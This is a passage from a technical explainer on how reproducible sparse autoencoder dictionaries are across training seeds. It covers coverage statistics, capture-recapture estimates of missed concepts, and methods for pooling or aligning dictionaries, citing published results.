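If one run finds a concept with probability p, the chance that at least one of R independent runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^R

For p = 0.1, it takes 29 runs to raise this chance to 95%. For p = 0.02 it takes 149.

The same formula shows how little a failed search proves. If none of R runs finds the concept, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so many misses would happen only 5% of the time:

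p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/R)

| Runs without a hit | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |

For large R, the bound is close to 3/R. When R is 5, a concept that every run misses could still turn up in nearly half of future runs.

The bound applies to one concept at a time, and the chance of missing at least one concept grows with the length of the list. Each of the 20 uncertain concepts in the example has a 1 in 32 chance of being missed by all five runs. There is a 47% chance that this happens to at least one of them, and it would then look exactly like the 20 concepts that no run can find.

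### Evaluation noise and false positives

So far, the calculation assumes that the check is always right. In practice, a good latent can fail on some sets of labelled texts, and a poor one can pass by luck. Let s be the chance that the check passes a concept that really has an adequate latent, and f the chance that it passes one that does not. A run then reports the concept as covered with probability

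qᵢ = s·pᵢ + f·(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose s is 0.9 and f is 0.05 for all 100 concepts on the list, and the researcher draws new labelled texts for each check. Average reported coverage falls from 70% to 64.5%, and two runs disagree on 22.7 concepts on average instead of 10. Checking one dictionary twice gives 15.5 disagreements on average, so about two thirds of the apparent effect of the seed would occur without any retraining.

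The difference between the two counts isolates the effect of training:

(22.7 − 15.5) ÷ (s − f)² = 7.2 ÷ 0.72 = 10

This works only if the repeated checks use different texts. If the researcher scores the same dictionary on the same texts again, every error recurs and the evaluation noise appears to be zero.

Measurements from other parts of machine learning show that the balance varies. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) is the closest parallel, because it studies which training problems a procedure lists when it labels their difficulty from a model's sampled answers. With 32 answers, lists from models trained with different seeds had a Jaccard similarity of 0.751, meaning that about 75% of the items on either list were on both. Two lists from the same model had a similarity of 0.798, so repeating the evaluation produced about 81% as much disagreement as changing the seed. With 128 answers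 the figure was about 74%, though it rests on a single pair of seeds.

A yes-or-no criterion may increase the share of variance that comes from noise. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds in the success rate of one type of network and 37% for another. For a yes-or-no verdict on each run, it accounted for 76%, although the estimate of the real seed effect on that verdict was very uncertain. A small difference in score can change the verdict on a run close to the cut-off, and coverage consists entirely of yes-or-no verdicts.

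*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling variance in the usual error bar. Chanin found little evaluation noise in most probing scores, but those scores are averages over datasets, so a coverage study would have to measure its own evaluation noise.

More training runs will not remove every false positive. If the labelled texts mention few noble gases other than xenon, a latent for noble gases in general could pass the test for xenon in every run, and xenon would seem to have a pᵢ of 1. Detecting this mistake would require labelled texts with examples of other noble gases, such as argon and krypton.

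### What several runs can estimate

With R runs, the best estimate of expected coverage is the average of the R coverage figures. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √R. For five runs in the example, the standard error is 1 point if the uncertain concepts are independent and 4.5 points if each run finds all or none of them. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the coverage figures follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one.

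Comparisons between two SAE designs need more caution, because chance affects both scores. Chanin calls a gap between two single scores reliable only if it exceeds about 3.9 times the standard deviation from five repeats. The factor is √2, for the two scores, times 2.78, the multiplier for a 95% interval based on five values. If we applied this rule to training runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, one SAE would have to cover nearly 9 more concepts in 100 than the other.

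The share of runs that found a concept is an estimate of its pᵢ, but it is much less precise than the average. With five runs, the estimate for a concept with an even chance of being found has a standard error of 0.22, and there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five runs agree. So, on average, one or two of the 20 uncertain concepts would appear to be always or never found.

The results for each concept are still worth publishing, because they can show whether the concepts are correlated. Half the average number of concepts on which two runs disagree estimates the variance the total would have if the concepts were independent. If the observed totals vary much more than that, some concepts probably tend to be covered or missed together.

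Statistics from a single run can give hints about pᵢ with less compute than repeated training. The classifier in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* ranks latents by how likely they are to recur, but its outputs can't yet be used as values of pᵢ because its training gives stable and unstable latents equal total weight, whatever their real proportions. Someone would first have to calibrate it against counts from repeated training.

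### Estimating what every run missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many animals or species their traps miss. In the simplest capture-recapture study, they mark the animals they catch, release them and trap again. If the second catch contains few marked animals, the population is probably large. With many traps, ecologists can use the number of species caught in only one or two of them to estimate how many others they may have missed.

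Capture-recapture could be applied to SAEs by treating each training run as a trap and each concept as a species. This is a proposal, as no published study appears to have done it. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) reviews the method for traps that record only whether a species was present. It gives each species its own detection probability, just as the coverage model does for each concept. Outside ecology, *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012) applied such estimators to lists compiled by crowd workers, and *STADS* (2018) applied them to software testing.

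Let Q₁ be the number of concepts that exactly one of R runs finds, and Q₂ the number that exactly two find. The estimate has three steps:

1. A concept that only one run found would have been a new discovery if that run had come last. On average, then, each run contributes Q₁ ÷ R discoveries of its own, which is roughly the number of new concepts to expect from one more run.
2. The concepts found once have an average probability of about 2Q₂ ÷ ((R − 1)Q₁) of appearing in a given run.
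3. Concepts that no run found should on average be no easier to find than those found once. Dividing the first quantity by the second therefore gives a lower bound on their number.

The result is known as the Chao2 estimator:

missed but findable concepts ≥ ((R − 1) ÷ R) × Q₁² ÷ (2Q₂)

For a fixed list, we already know how many concepts no run found. We can use the estimator to estimate how many of them further runs would find. Suppose that five runs on the list of 100 find 79 concepts, with Q₁ = 3 and Q₂ = 6. The estimated number of findable concepts among the 21 missing is then 0.6. In this example the true number is one, and the other 20 have no chance of being found. The 95% confidence interval that Chao and Colwell recommend runs from 0.06 to 6.2. By their formula for the extra effort required, about five more runs should be enough to find the estimated remainder.

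The first step is less accurate with few runs. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) proves that the error of Q₁ ÷ R shrinks at the best possible rate as the number of samples grows, and notes that its bias is negligible for any reasonable sample size. Five runs are too few for the bias to be negligible. In the example, the estimate averages 0.62 new concepts in the sixth run, while the true expectation is 0.31. The errors in the first and second steps cancel when the uncertain concepts are all equally likely, so the final estimate is still right on average.

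### Why unequal probabilities make it a lower bound

The third step is exact only if the concepts that no run found have the same average probability of being found as those that exactly one run found. Error comes from differences in probability among the rarely found concepts, since nearly every run finds the concepts with high probabilities.

If the example's 20 unfindable concepts instead have a 5% chance each of appearing in a run, an average of 16.1 findable concepts are still missing after five runs. The expected values of Q₁ and Q₂ are 7.2 and 6.7, so the formula gives 3.1 missing concepts. Most of the concepts found twice have an even chance of appearing in a run, so the formula treats the missing ones as if their chance were 46%, when it averages about 7%. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns of this severe underestimate in very uneven populations. Chao and Colwell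 describe an improved version that also uses the concepts found three and four times, but it only raises the estimate to 3.9.

One remedy is to group the concepts by something that predicts how easy they are to find. Kurtz (2013) notes in *Local Log-linear Models for Capture-Recapture* that the evaluation of the 2000 United States census used more than 400 such groups. For SAEs, the natural choice is a concept's frequency in the training text, which researchers can estimate even for concepts that no run found. If frequency perfectly separated the two kinds of uncertain concept, the formula would give 0.6 for one group and 15.5 for the other, for the correct total of 16.1.

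That result uses average counts, but real counts from five runs would be too small. About two times in three, none of the 20 rare concepts would appear in exactly two runs, so the formula would need a substitute for its denominator. Kurtz's method also assumes that the grouping variable explains all the variation in the probabilities, but firing frequency is a poor predictor of whether a latent recurs.

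False positives push the estimate the other way. Suppose each of the 20 unfindable concepts in the original example passes the test by mistake in 2% of runs. Most of those that pass do so in only one run, so they add almost entirely to Q₁. These false positives raise the average estimate from 0.6 to about 1.6 concepts.

Even without such errors, the lower bound holds only on average, and a single estimate can be too high. *STADS* reports a week of testing on an image-processing program with a fuzzer, a tool that generates random inputs to find bugs. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 distinct paths through the program, and the version of the estimator for such data gave a total of about 6,370. After seven days, it had found 5,392, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. Unlike separately seeded runs, the fuzzer's samples were not independent, because it bases new inputs on old ones,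 but the example is still a reason not to treat an early estimate as a guaranteed minimum.

*STADS* also notes that its estimates cover only what that fuzzer can reach. An estimate from repeated runs at one width likewise covers only the concepts that SAEs of that width can learn. If xenon requires a wider dictionary, the method won't count it among the findable concepts.

### Why latents are not species

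One could try to apply the same method to all the latents, without the list, to estimate how many different ones a recipe could produce. Published runs provide some of the numbers needed. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of each dictionary's 32,768 latents had no match in the other eight. By the first step above, a tenth run should add about 11,500 latents that none of the nine contains.

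Gerasimov and colleagues' runs suggest an even larger pool of possible latents. Each of their GPT-2 dictionaries had about 1,600 unstable latents, and each unstable latent appears in at most one run in 20. The training recipe must therefore be able to produce at least 1,600 ÷ 0.05 = 32,000 unstable latents, about twice the width of one dictionary. Another estimator that Kurtz uses follows the same logic, counting a unit with a one in 20 chance of detection as 20 units.

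Both calculations assume that we can tell whether two runs found the same thing. A bird belongs to the same species whichever trap catches it, but latents are matched only by similarity, which doesn't sort them into distinct groups. For example, suppose three decoder vectors lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The middle vector has a cosine of 0.77 with each of the others, so it matches both at the 0.7 threshold, but the outer two have a cosine of only 0.17 and don't match each other. If we go through the vectors one at a time and drop any that match one we have kept, we end up with one latent if we start with the middle vector and two if we start with an outer one.

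Feature splitting distorts the count further. If one run has a single punctuation latent and another has split it into three, the method may record four species, each found in only one run. That raises Q₁ and increases the estimated size of the unseen population, although the two runs represent much the same concepts.

For a continuous concept such as hue, each run can place its latents at new angles, so there may be no fixed population of latents to count. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as an exhaustive list of what the model uses. On that view, the number of unseen latents depends on the matching threshold as much as on the model. A list of concepts avoids this problem because people fix its entries in advance. Xenon, for example, remains one entry no matter how many latents a run uses for it.

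## Pooling several dictionaries

A team that has trained several SAEs on the same activations can combine them instead of picking one. It can check each dictionary against the concept list and take a vote on each concept, merge the latents into a single dictionary, or keep all the dictionaries and average their reconstructions. These methods differ in how they treat concepts that only some runs find.

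### Voting on each concept

Voting needs no matching of latents. Each run gives a yes or no for xenon, and a rule turns the answers into one verdict. The union rule counts a concept as covered if any run finds it, while a consensus rule asks for a minimum number of runs, such as a majority or all of them. If each run finds concept i independently with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least m of R runs find it is

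Σ from j = m to R of (R choose j) × pᵢ^j × (1 − pᵢ)^(R − j)

The table below applies this to the earlier list of 100 concepts, of which 60 are found in every run, 20 are never found and 20 have an even chance of being found in each run. The last column compares two teams that each train five SAEs.

| Rule | Expected coverage | Standard deviation | Average disagreements between two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
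| One run, no vote | 70% | 2.2 points | 10 |
| Any of five runs | 79.4% | 0.8 points | 1.2 |
| Majority (three or more of five) | 70% | 2.2 points | 10 |
| All five runs | 60.6% | 0.8 points | 1.2 |

The union misses an uncertain concept only if all five runs miss it, which happens one time in 32. Keeping only the concepts found in all five runs includes an uncertain concept just as rarely. Each rule therefore gives nearly the same list when repeated with five new runs, but the union's list is about 19 concepts longer.

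Taking a majority vote over five runs makes the list no steadier for concepts that each run has an even chance of finding, because those concepts also have an even chance of winning the vote. Voting helps when the chance is further from 50%. If each run finds a concept 80% of the time, a majority of five finds it 94% of the time, and the chance that two teams disagree about it falls from 32% to 11%.

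Union coverage of 79.4% doesn't mean that the SAEs are better than ones with 70% coverage, because both figures come from the same runs. Union coverage also rises with the number of runs pooled, so it means little unless the team reports how many it used.

The union also includes concepts that pass the test by accident. If each of the 20 unfindable concepts does so in 2% of runs, its chance of passing at least once is 9.6% over five runs and 18% over ten. Ten runs would then add about 3.7 false entries to the list. Requiring a concept to pass in a majority of five runs would exclude almost all of them, as long as the accidental passes are independent.

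Requiring a concept to pass in every run, by contrast, can undercount coverage. If the check passes only 90% of the concepts that have a good latent, and its errors are independent across runs, a concept that every run has learned passes all five checks 59% of the time. Reported coverage under the unanimous rule would fall from 60.6% to about 36%. A majority rule would keep 99% of those concepts, so anyone who wants a strict consensus should first reduce the evaluation noise or allow one or two runs to fail.

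### Why latents cannot simply be added together

Merging latents produces one dictionary that other people can use, but it requires deciding when two latents are the same. Early evidence on this came from *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), in which Bussmann and Leask moved latents between SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2.

They first added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one and measured the reconstruction error. Of the 657 latents whose highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was at most 0.7, 628 lowered the error. Of the 879 closer ones, 598 raised it, because the smaller SAE already represented that information and adding them duplicated it in the reconstruction. Adding all 657 latents from the first group together lowered the error by almost 10%.

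They used this to build what they called a Frankenstein SAE. They started with the smallest dictionary, went through the larger ones in order of size, and added every latent whose cosine similarity to everything already in the collection was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens, because the remaining overlap between latents caused some double counting. The result had about 40,000 latents and reconstructed better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. The source SAEs had about 97,500 latents in total, so the training budget was similar.

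The comparison makes the stitched SAE look better than it is, because many more of its latents are active at once. A stitched dictionary of 10,485 latents used 110 per token, while an ordinary one of 12,288 used 44. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that a lower sparsity penalty would also have reduced the error.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They linked every pair of latents above the threshold, then swapped each connected group in the small SAE for the corresponding group in the large one. They concluded that small SAEs are incomplete, since larger ones contain information they lack, and that large SAEs are not made of indivisible units. For example, a latent for Einstein breaks down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and a large dictionary may have a latent for blue squares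 where a small one has separate latents for "blue" and "square".

A pool drawn from several widths could hold both a general concept and its special cases, which helps if the list of concepts includes both. But the cut-off for counting latents as duplicates did not carry over between models. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, in both cases after looking at the data.

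### A pooled dictionary from seeds alone

For SAEs that differ only in their seed, Gerasimov and colleagues use a similar recipe, but limit the size of the result:

1. Go through the latents of all the source SAEs one at a time, and add each to the pool only if its cosine with everything already there is below 0.7.
2. Estimate each pooled latent's reappearance probability from the source SAEs.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest probabilities, which is the width of one source SAE.
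4. Tune it on about 2 million tokens, against 1 billion for each source SAE.

Step 1 alone gives a union pool, which can become very large. Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia dictionaries would contribute roughly 103,000 latents with no match in any other run, three times the width of one dictionary, in addition to the latents that recur. Steps 2 and 3 turn the pool into a consensus dictionary. They select latents by rank instead of requiring each one to appear in a fixed share of runs.

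After tuning, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. When Gerasimov and colleagues instead started from the 16,384 least recurrent latents, the resulting SAE was worse than one tuned for equally long from random weights. With four source SAEs, most of the selected latents were already highly recurrent, and the unstable share kept falling as the researchers added more SAEs.

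Their GPT-2 figures suggest why the selection can avoid unstable latents. Each run has about 8,500 stable latents and 6,200 intermediate ones. The intermediate latents reappear about 60% of the time, so the runs together contain at least 6,200 ÷ 0.6, or about 10,400, different ones. If we count latents as distinct items, there are at least 18,900 or so stable and intermediate candidates, more than enough to fill the 16,384 places.

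On SAEBench, the pooled dictionary roughly matched a standard TopK SAE:

| Test | Standard SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Single-latent probing | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted change to one probe, 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The gain in probing is 0.017, about half the difference that Chanin considered reliable between two single scores on the same kind of test. The table supports the claim that pooling does little harm, but not that it improves the latents.

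Gerasimov and colleagues present this as a way to gain stability without losing explained variance. They note that it uses several training runs, so it doesn't show that one run could do the same. The tuning also undid part of the stability gain. In the case they show, every selected latent had a reappearance probability of roughly 0.3 or more before tuning, and some fell below that afterwards.

### Clustering, and precedents in other fields

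The pool in step 1 depends on the order of the SAEs, as in the earlier example of three decoder vectors 40 degrees apart. Clustering avoids this by comparing all latents at once. It links every pair of latents whose similarity is above the threshold, treats each connected set as one group, counts how many runs contributed to each group and keeps one representative latent from it.

Connected groups can form chains, in which a middle vector matches both of its neighbours but the neighbours don't match each other. Requiring every pair in a group to match prevents chains, but then the middle vector can be grouped with only one neighbour.

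Merging similar latents into one representative also takes care. If two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of c, their average has a cosine similarity of √((1 + c) ÷ 2) with each, which is 0.92 when c is 0.7. The merged latent also needs an encoder vector and an offset, and averaging those may change when the latent fires. Some retraining is probably necessary, as it was for the stitched SAEs.

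Other fields have handled the same problem for two decades. Independent component analysis separates mixed signals, such as brain recordings, into their sources, and its results depend on the starting point. Icasso, which Johan Himberg and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2003, runs the analysis many times, clusters all the components by their correlation, and scores each cluster by how compact and isolated it is. Consensus non-negative matrix factorisation, used to find groups of genes that are active together, pools the components of many runs, discards those far from any neighbour, and takes the median of each remaining cluster. Both methods usually look for tens of components, so a person can inspect the clusters, which isn't practical with 16,384 latents.

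Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published in 2010, repeats a selection on random halves of the data and keeps the variables that a large share of the halves select. It comes with a guarantee. If each repeat selects q of p variables on average and the required share is π, then under certain assumptions the expected number of false selections is at most

q² ÷ ((2π − 1) × p)

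For a coverage check that finds 70 of 100 concepts and requires 90% agreement, the bound is 61 false entries, which is too many for the bound to be useful. The guarantee is more useful for searches that pick a few items from many. The idea of changing the data between repeats is still worth borrowing, since most SAE studies change only the starting weights.

Researchers can also train a single dictionary jointly instead of matching several afterwards. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for four different language models in *SharedSAE*. The latents' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of separate SAEs matched after training. But joint training imposes this agreement, so it can't show which latents independent runs would find.

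### What a consensus leaves out

A consensus rule favours concepts that are easy to find. If each run has a 10% chance of finding a rare concept, a union of five runs finds it 41% of the time, while a majority vote finds it less than 1% of the time. Someone looking for a latent for a rare concept, such as a particular nerve agent, would do worse with a majority vote over five runs than with a single run.

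Recurrence is also a poor guide to importance in some models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for five anisotropic models, whose activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In these models, the 50 latents most important to the model were shared between seeds only 5% to 11% of the time, compared with 47% to 63% for the whole dictionary. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 did not recur. The SAEs divide up the direction of greatest variance differently in each run, so a strict consensus would delete nearly all of these latents.

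This seems to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding, also on GPT-2, that unstable latents contribute little, but their random samples could easily have missed a few dozen important latents. Every run represents the direction in question, so the loss would affect a consensus of latents more than a vote on concepts. The pooled SAEs' explained variance is close to the baseline, which suggests that the pool or the tuning supplied replacements.

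### Averaging the outputs

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt two methods that are standard in supervised learning. In naive bagging, they train J SAEs that differ only in their starting weights and average the reconstructions:

x̂ = (1/J) × (x̂₁ + x̂₂ + … + x̂_J)

Naive bagging is provably the same as joining all the dictionaries into one and dividing every latent activation by J, the number of dictionaries. It is therefore a union pool that keeps the duplicates, and the division prevents the double counting that Bussmann and Leask ran into. Ordinary bagging also resamples the data for each model, but naive bagging does not, in order to isolate the effect of the starting weights.

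In boosting, the SAEs train one after another. The first learns to reconstruct the activations, the second learns to reconstruct the error left by the first, and so on. The final reconstruction is the sum of all the outputs.

The experiments used ReLU SAEs on GELU-1L (a one-layer language model), TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The training data was 800 million tokens from the Pile, and the test data was 7 million others. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents, and each ensemble had eight SAEs. The control was a single "expanded" SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble. Stability here is the average cosine similarity between a latent and its closest match in any of four repeats of the whole procedure.

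| Model | Measure | One SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | explained variance | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| GELU-1L | stability | 0.705 | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia 160M | explained variance | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Pythia 160M | stability | 0.677 | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2 2B | explained variance | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
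| Gemma 2 2B | stability | 0.581 | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

Naive bagging reduces only the part of the error that varies with the seed. Gadgil and colleagues show that the expected squared error is the sum of a fixed part and a seed-dependent part, and that averaging J runs divides the second part by J. Their results and this formula imply that the seed-dependent part is about 18% of one SAE's error on GELU-1L, 29% on Pythia and 77% on Gemma. On the first two models, most of the error would remain however many runs they averaged.

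The higher stability of naive bagging is probably an artefact of the measure. The latents in the ensemble are the same ones the separate SAEs learned, so none became more reproducible. But each latent's closest counterpart is now chosen from 32 other SAEs instead of four, and the best match improves with more candidates.

Gadgil and colleagues also tested concept detection on four tasks: the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the programming language of code, the topic of news articles and the language of European Parliament texts. For each, they chose the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept, and fitted a classifier to it. These are the average accuracies over the four tasks:

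| Model | One SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 75% | 74% | 76% | 75% |
| Pythia 160M | 80% | 79% | 82% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 75% | 83% | 80% |

Naive bagging scores highest on all three models, as one would expect if it can choose the best version of a concept from eight runs. The gains over one SAE are small, between 1 and 5 points, and the error margins on single tasks often reach 2 to 4 points. The tasks are broad categories that a typical run detects fairly well, so the results are weak evidence about concepts that a run might miss altogether.

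The duplicates lower scores when a task uses several latents. With five latents per concept on Pythia 70M, naive bagging averaged 79%, against 83% for a single SAE, presumably because the five best latents were often copies of one another. One SAEBench test switches off the latents for one class and checks whether this degrades only that class's probe. On Pythia 160M, naive bagging scored only 0.016 on this test, against 0.264 for a single SAE. Gadgil and colleagues attribute results like this to redundant latents, since the remaining copies still carry the information.

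Boosting avoids these copies, and its five-latent average on Pythia 70M was 84%. Its later SAEs learn narrower concepts. On Pythia 160M, one latent from the first SAE responded to programming terms in general, while one from the last responded to particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". But boosted ensembles agreed with each other no better than single SAEs did, so boosting finds more in one attempt without making the results more repeatable.

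### One wider dictionary as a control

A union of eight dictionaries has eight times as many latents as one of them, and more latents usually cover more concepts. The fair comparison is therefore with one dictionary of the same total width. Gadgil and colleagues include such a dictionary, an expanded SAE, but they give it as many active latents as the boosted ensemble. This is a problem because, on Pythia, eight SAEs with k = 128 can activate 1,024 latents per token in a space of only 768 dimensions.

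With that many active latents, sparsity hardly constrains the dictionary. The expanded SAE's stability of 0.204 is close to 0.19, the bound on the average for random directions with that number of candidates. It is therefore unsurprising that the ensembles look more stable, and the result doesn't show that wide dictionaries are unreliable at ordinary sparsity. A better control for a coverage check would have the ensemble's total width but the k of a single SAE.

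Under the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with eight times as many working latents should have a frequency cut-off eight times lower, which suggests that such a control would be hard to beat on rare concepts. Pooling eight seeds does not change each run's cut-off, but it gives a concept with a 10% chance per run a 57% chance of appearing at least once. Pooling does better on general concepts, which a wider dictionary may split or absorb, so the comparison should count both rare and general concepts.

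### What pooling costs

Gadgil and colleagues report these training times on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor:

| | GELU-1L | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 3.0 hours | 5.7 hours | 11.1 hours |
| Expanded SAE | 19.0 hours | 29.5 hours | 59.7 hours |
| Naive bagging, eight SAEs | 24.3 hours | 45.7 hours | 88.9 hours |
| Boosting, eight SAEs | 32.4 hours | 48.3 hours | 125.4 hours |

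The expanded SAE took 22% to 35% less time to train than eight separate ones. SAEs with different seeds can train on eight processors at once and finish as quickly as one SAE, which boosting can't do. Explaining the latents adds further work, since an ensemble that keeps its duplicates has eight times as many latents as a single SAE.

Predicting which latents recur is a less compute-intensive way to build a consensus list. The classifier in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* needs repeated runs only once, to produce its training labels. It ranked the latents of a dictionary trained with another seed almost exactly as well as a classifier fitted to that dictionary. In a check with five seeds, its AUROC advantage over firing frequency grew slightly, from 0.265 to 0.291.

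### Which rule suits which question

A union of dictionaries is useful for testing whether a training recipe can find a concept at all. A safety team looking for a bioweapons latent needs only one good latent, even if four other runs lack it. The best latent in the union needs the same checks as a latent from a single dictionary, except that the baseline should be a union of untrained SAEs.

A consensus list is the better choice for identifying concepts that another team would also find. The number of runs in which a concept must appear should depend on how noisy the evaluation is. Requiring four out of five runs allows for one failed check. The list will favor common concepts, so a concept's absence from it is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

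The average coverage of the individual dictionaries is the right estimate of how much one new dictionary will cover. Counting every concept that at least one dictionary covers gives too high an estimate, and counting only the concepts that all of them cover gives one that is too low.

Before using pooled dictionaries to switch off a concept inside a model, researchers need to remove or group duplicate latents. Otherwise they may disable one copy of a latent and leave others active.

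## Training methods designed to make runs agree

Pooling combines finished dictionaries that disagree. Other researchers change the training so that separate runs learn similar dictionaries and one run might be enough. Their methods restrict where decoder vectors can point, how large the weights can grow or how the SAE decides which latents fire. The danger for a coverage check is that these methods may also remove concepts from the dictionaries as they reduce disagreement.

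### Building latents out of data points

In an ordinary SAE, a decoder vector can point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require it to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activation vectors is impractical, so they first group the vectors into 32,000 clusters with the K-means algorithm and use the cluster centres instead. The dictionary is

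D = WC + Λ

where the rows of C are the fixed centres, each row of W holds one latent's weights, and Λ is a small correction that lets decoder vectors stray a little from the averages. Training adjusts only W and Λ.

On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the average cosine of matched decoder vectors across four seeds was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.93 for archetypal SAEs with the correction. Explained variance was nearly the same (89.5% against 89.3%).

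Fel and colleagues also measured whether the dictionaries contained known concepts. The last layer of an image classifier has one direction per class, so they found the decoder vector closest to each class direction and averaged the similarities. With 32,000 latents, the average rose from 0.17 to 0.56 on one classifier, from 0.31 to 0.62 on another and from 0.29 to 0.50 on a third. An average of 0.56 means that at least a fifth of the classes had no latent above the usual threshold of 0.7. With only 512 latents, the same version did worse than TopK on the first classifier.

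In a second test, each image was a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and the SAE had one latent per object. The score was how accurately the best latent for each object detected it. On DINOv2, this accuracy rose from 0.81 for TopK to 0.94. The gain is larger than it looks, because a latent that never fires is right 80% of the time when there are 20 objects and 56% of the time when there are nine.

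It is less clear why the archetypal runs agree so well. Fel and colleagues standardised the activations, which normally means subtracting the average. The centres then average to zero, so for any direction the activations span, some weighted average of the centres points that way. In principle, the rule therefore limits only the length of the decoder vectors, which the latent activations can make up for. The published pseudocode also starts each decoder vector at one of the centres instead of at a random point, so if the runs share the centres, they also share a starting dictionary. Testing a TopK SAE that starts from the same centres, and archetypal SAEs with the clustering repeated for every seed, would help to settle this.

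In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to include archetypal SAEs in a comparison of several designs, but left them out after failing to get stable results in their settings.

### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests the much simpler change of adding the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights to the loss. The decoder vectors in its language-model experiments have a fixed length, so the penalty affects only the encoder.

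The experiments used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia 70M and compared three seeds. The penalty raised the share of living latents that passed the strict test, which requires both the encoder and decoder to agree, from under 2% to about 35%. Regularised SAEs also often had among the best trade-offs on SAEBench and in how well their reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions.

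But the penalty left most latents dead, with only 1,699 surviving at k = 40. The 35 per cent of these that were shared come to about 600 latents, against fewer than 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared latents may have only doubled while their share rose more than 17-fold. Many of the survivors were also hard to explain. In random samples of 300 latents from each SAE, all 300 from the ordinary SAE got a valid automatic explanation, compared with 185 from the regularised one. This suggests that the number of explainable latents fell from about 16,000 to about 1,000.

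The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective width, but they did not train a small ordinary SAE for comparison. They also warn that the many dead latents limit uses that require comprehensive coverage. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applies here, losing 90% of the working latents would mean that a concept had to be about ten times as common to get its own latent.

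Agreement between the baseline runs is also suspiciously low. Fewer than 10% of decoder vectors had a close counterpart, whereas *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that 64% matched in both of two other runs on the same layer of the same model. The penalty may help better-trained SAEs much less.

### Coupling copies during training

A third approach trains several copies at once and pulls them together. An early version, by Negri, Bergamini and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Representation of Composite Data with Replicated Autoencoders*, was meant to find better solutions, and agreement was only the means. They trained R copies of an autoencoder from different starting weights, each tied to a central copy:

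loss = Σᵣ (loss of copy r) + λ Σᵣ ‖wᵣ − w*‖²

Here wᵣ and w* are the weights of copy r and the central copy, and λ grows during training. If one copy gets stuck in a narrow, overfitted solution, the others are probably elsewhere and will pull it out. At the end, the researchers usually keep only the central copy.

Negri and colleagues tested this on artificial data made by overlaying a few binary patterns from a fixed list. With 80 patterns, single and coupled autoencoders both recovered all of them. With 160, only the coupled ones did, and with 240 or more, the coupled ones recovered about 40% more patterns than the single ones. Unlike SAEs, however, these autoencoders had several layers and a narrow middle. Recovery also depended on both λ and a sparsity penalty, which Negri and colleagues set close to its best value.

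In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) use mutual feature regularization, which trains SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar latents, on the theory that features found by several SAEs are more likely to be real. In one experiment, they trained two SAEs on 100 million artificial data points with 512 true features in 256 dimensions. About 36 features were active at once, and they set k to 36 to match. The number of active features is unknown for real models.

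Artificial data are a suitable test for this method because joint training makes the paired SAEs agree, as it does in *SharedSAE*. A fair measure of reproducibility would compare SAEs from two pairs trained independently of each other.

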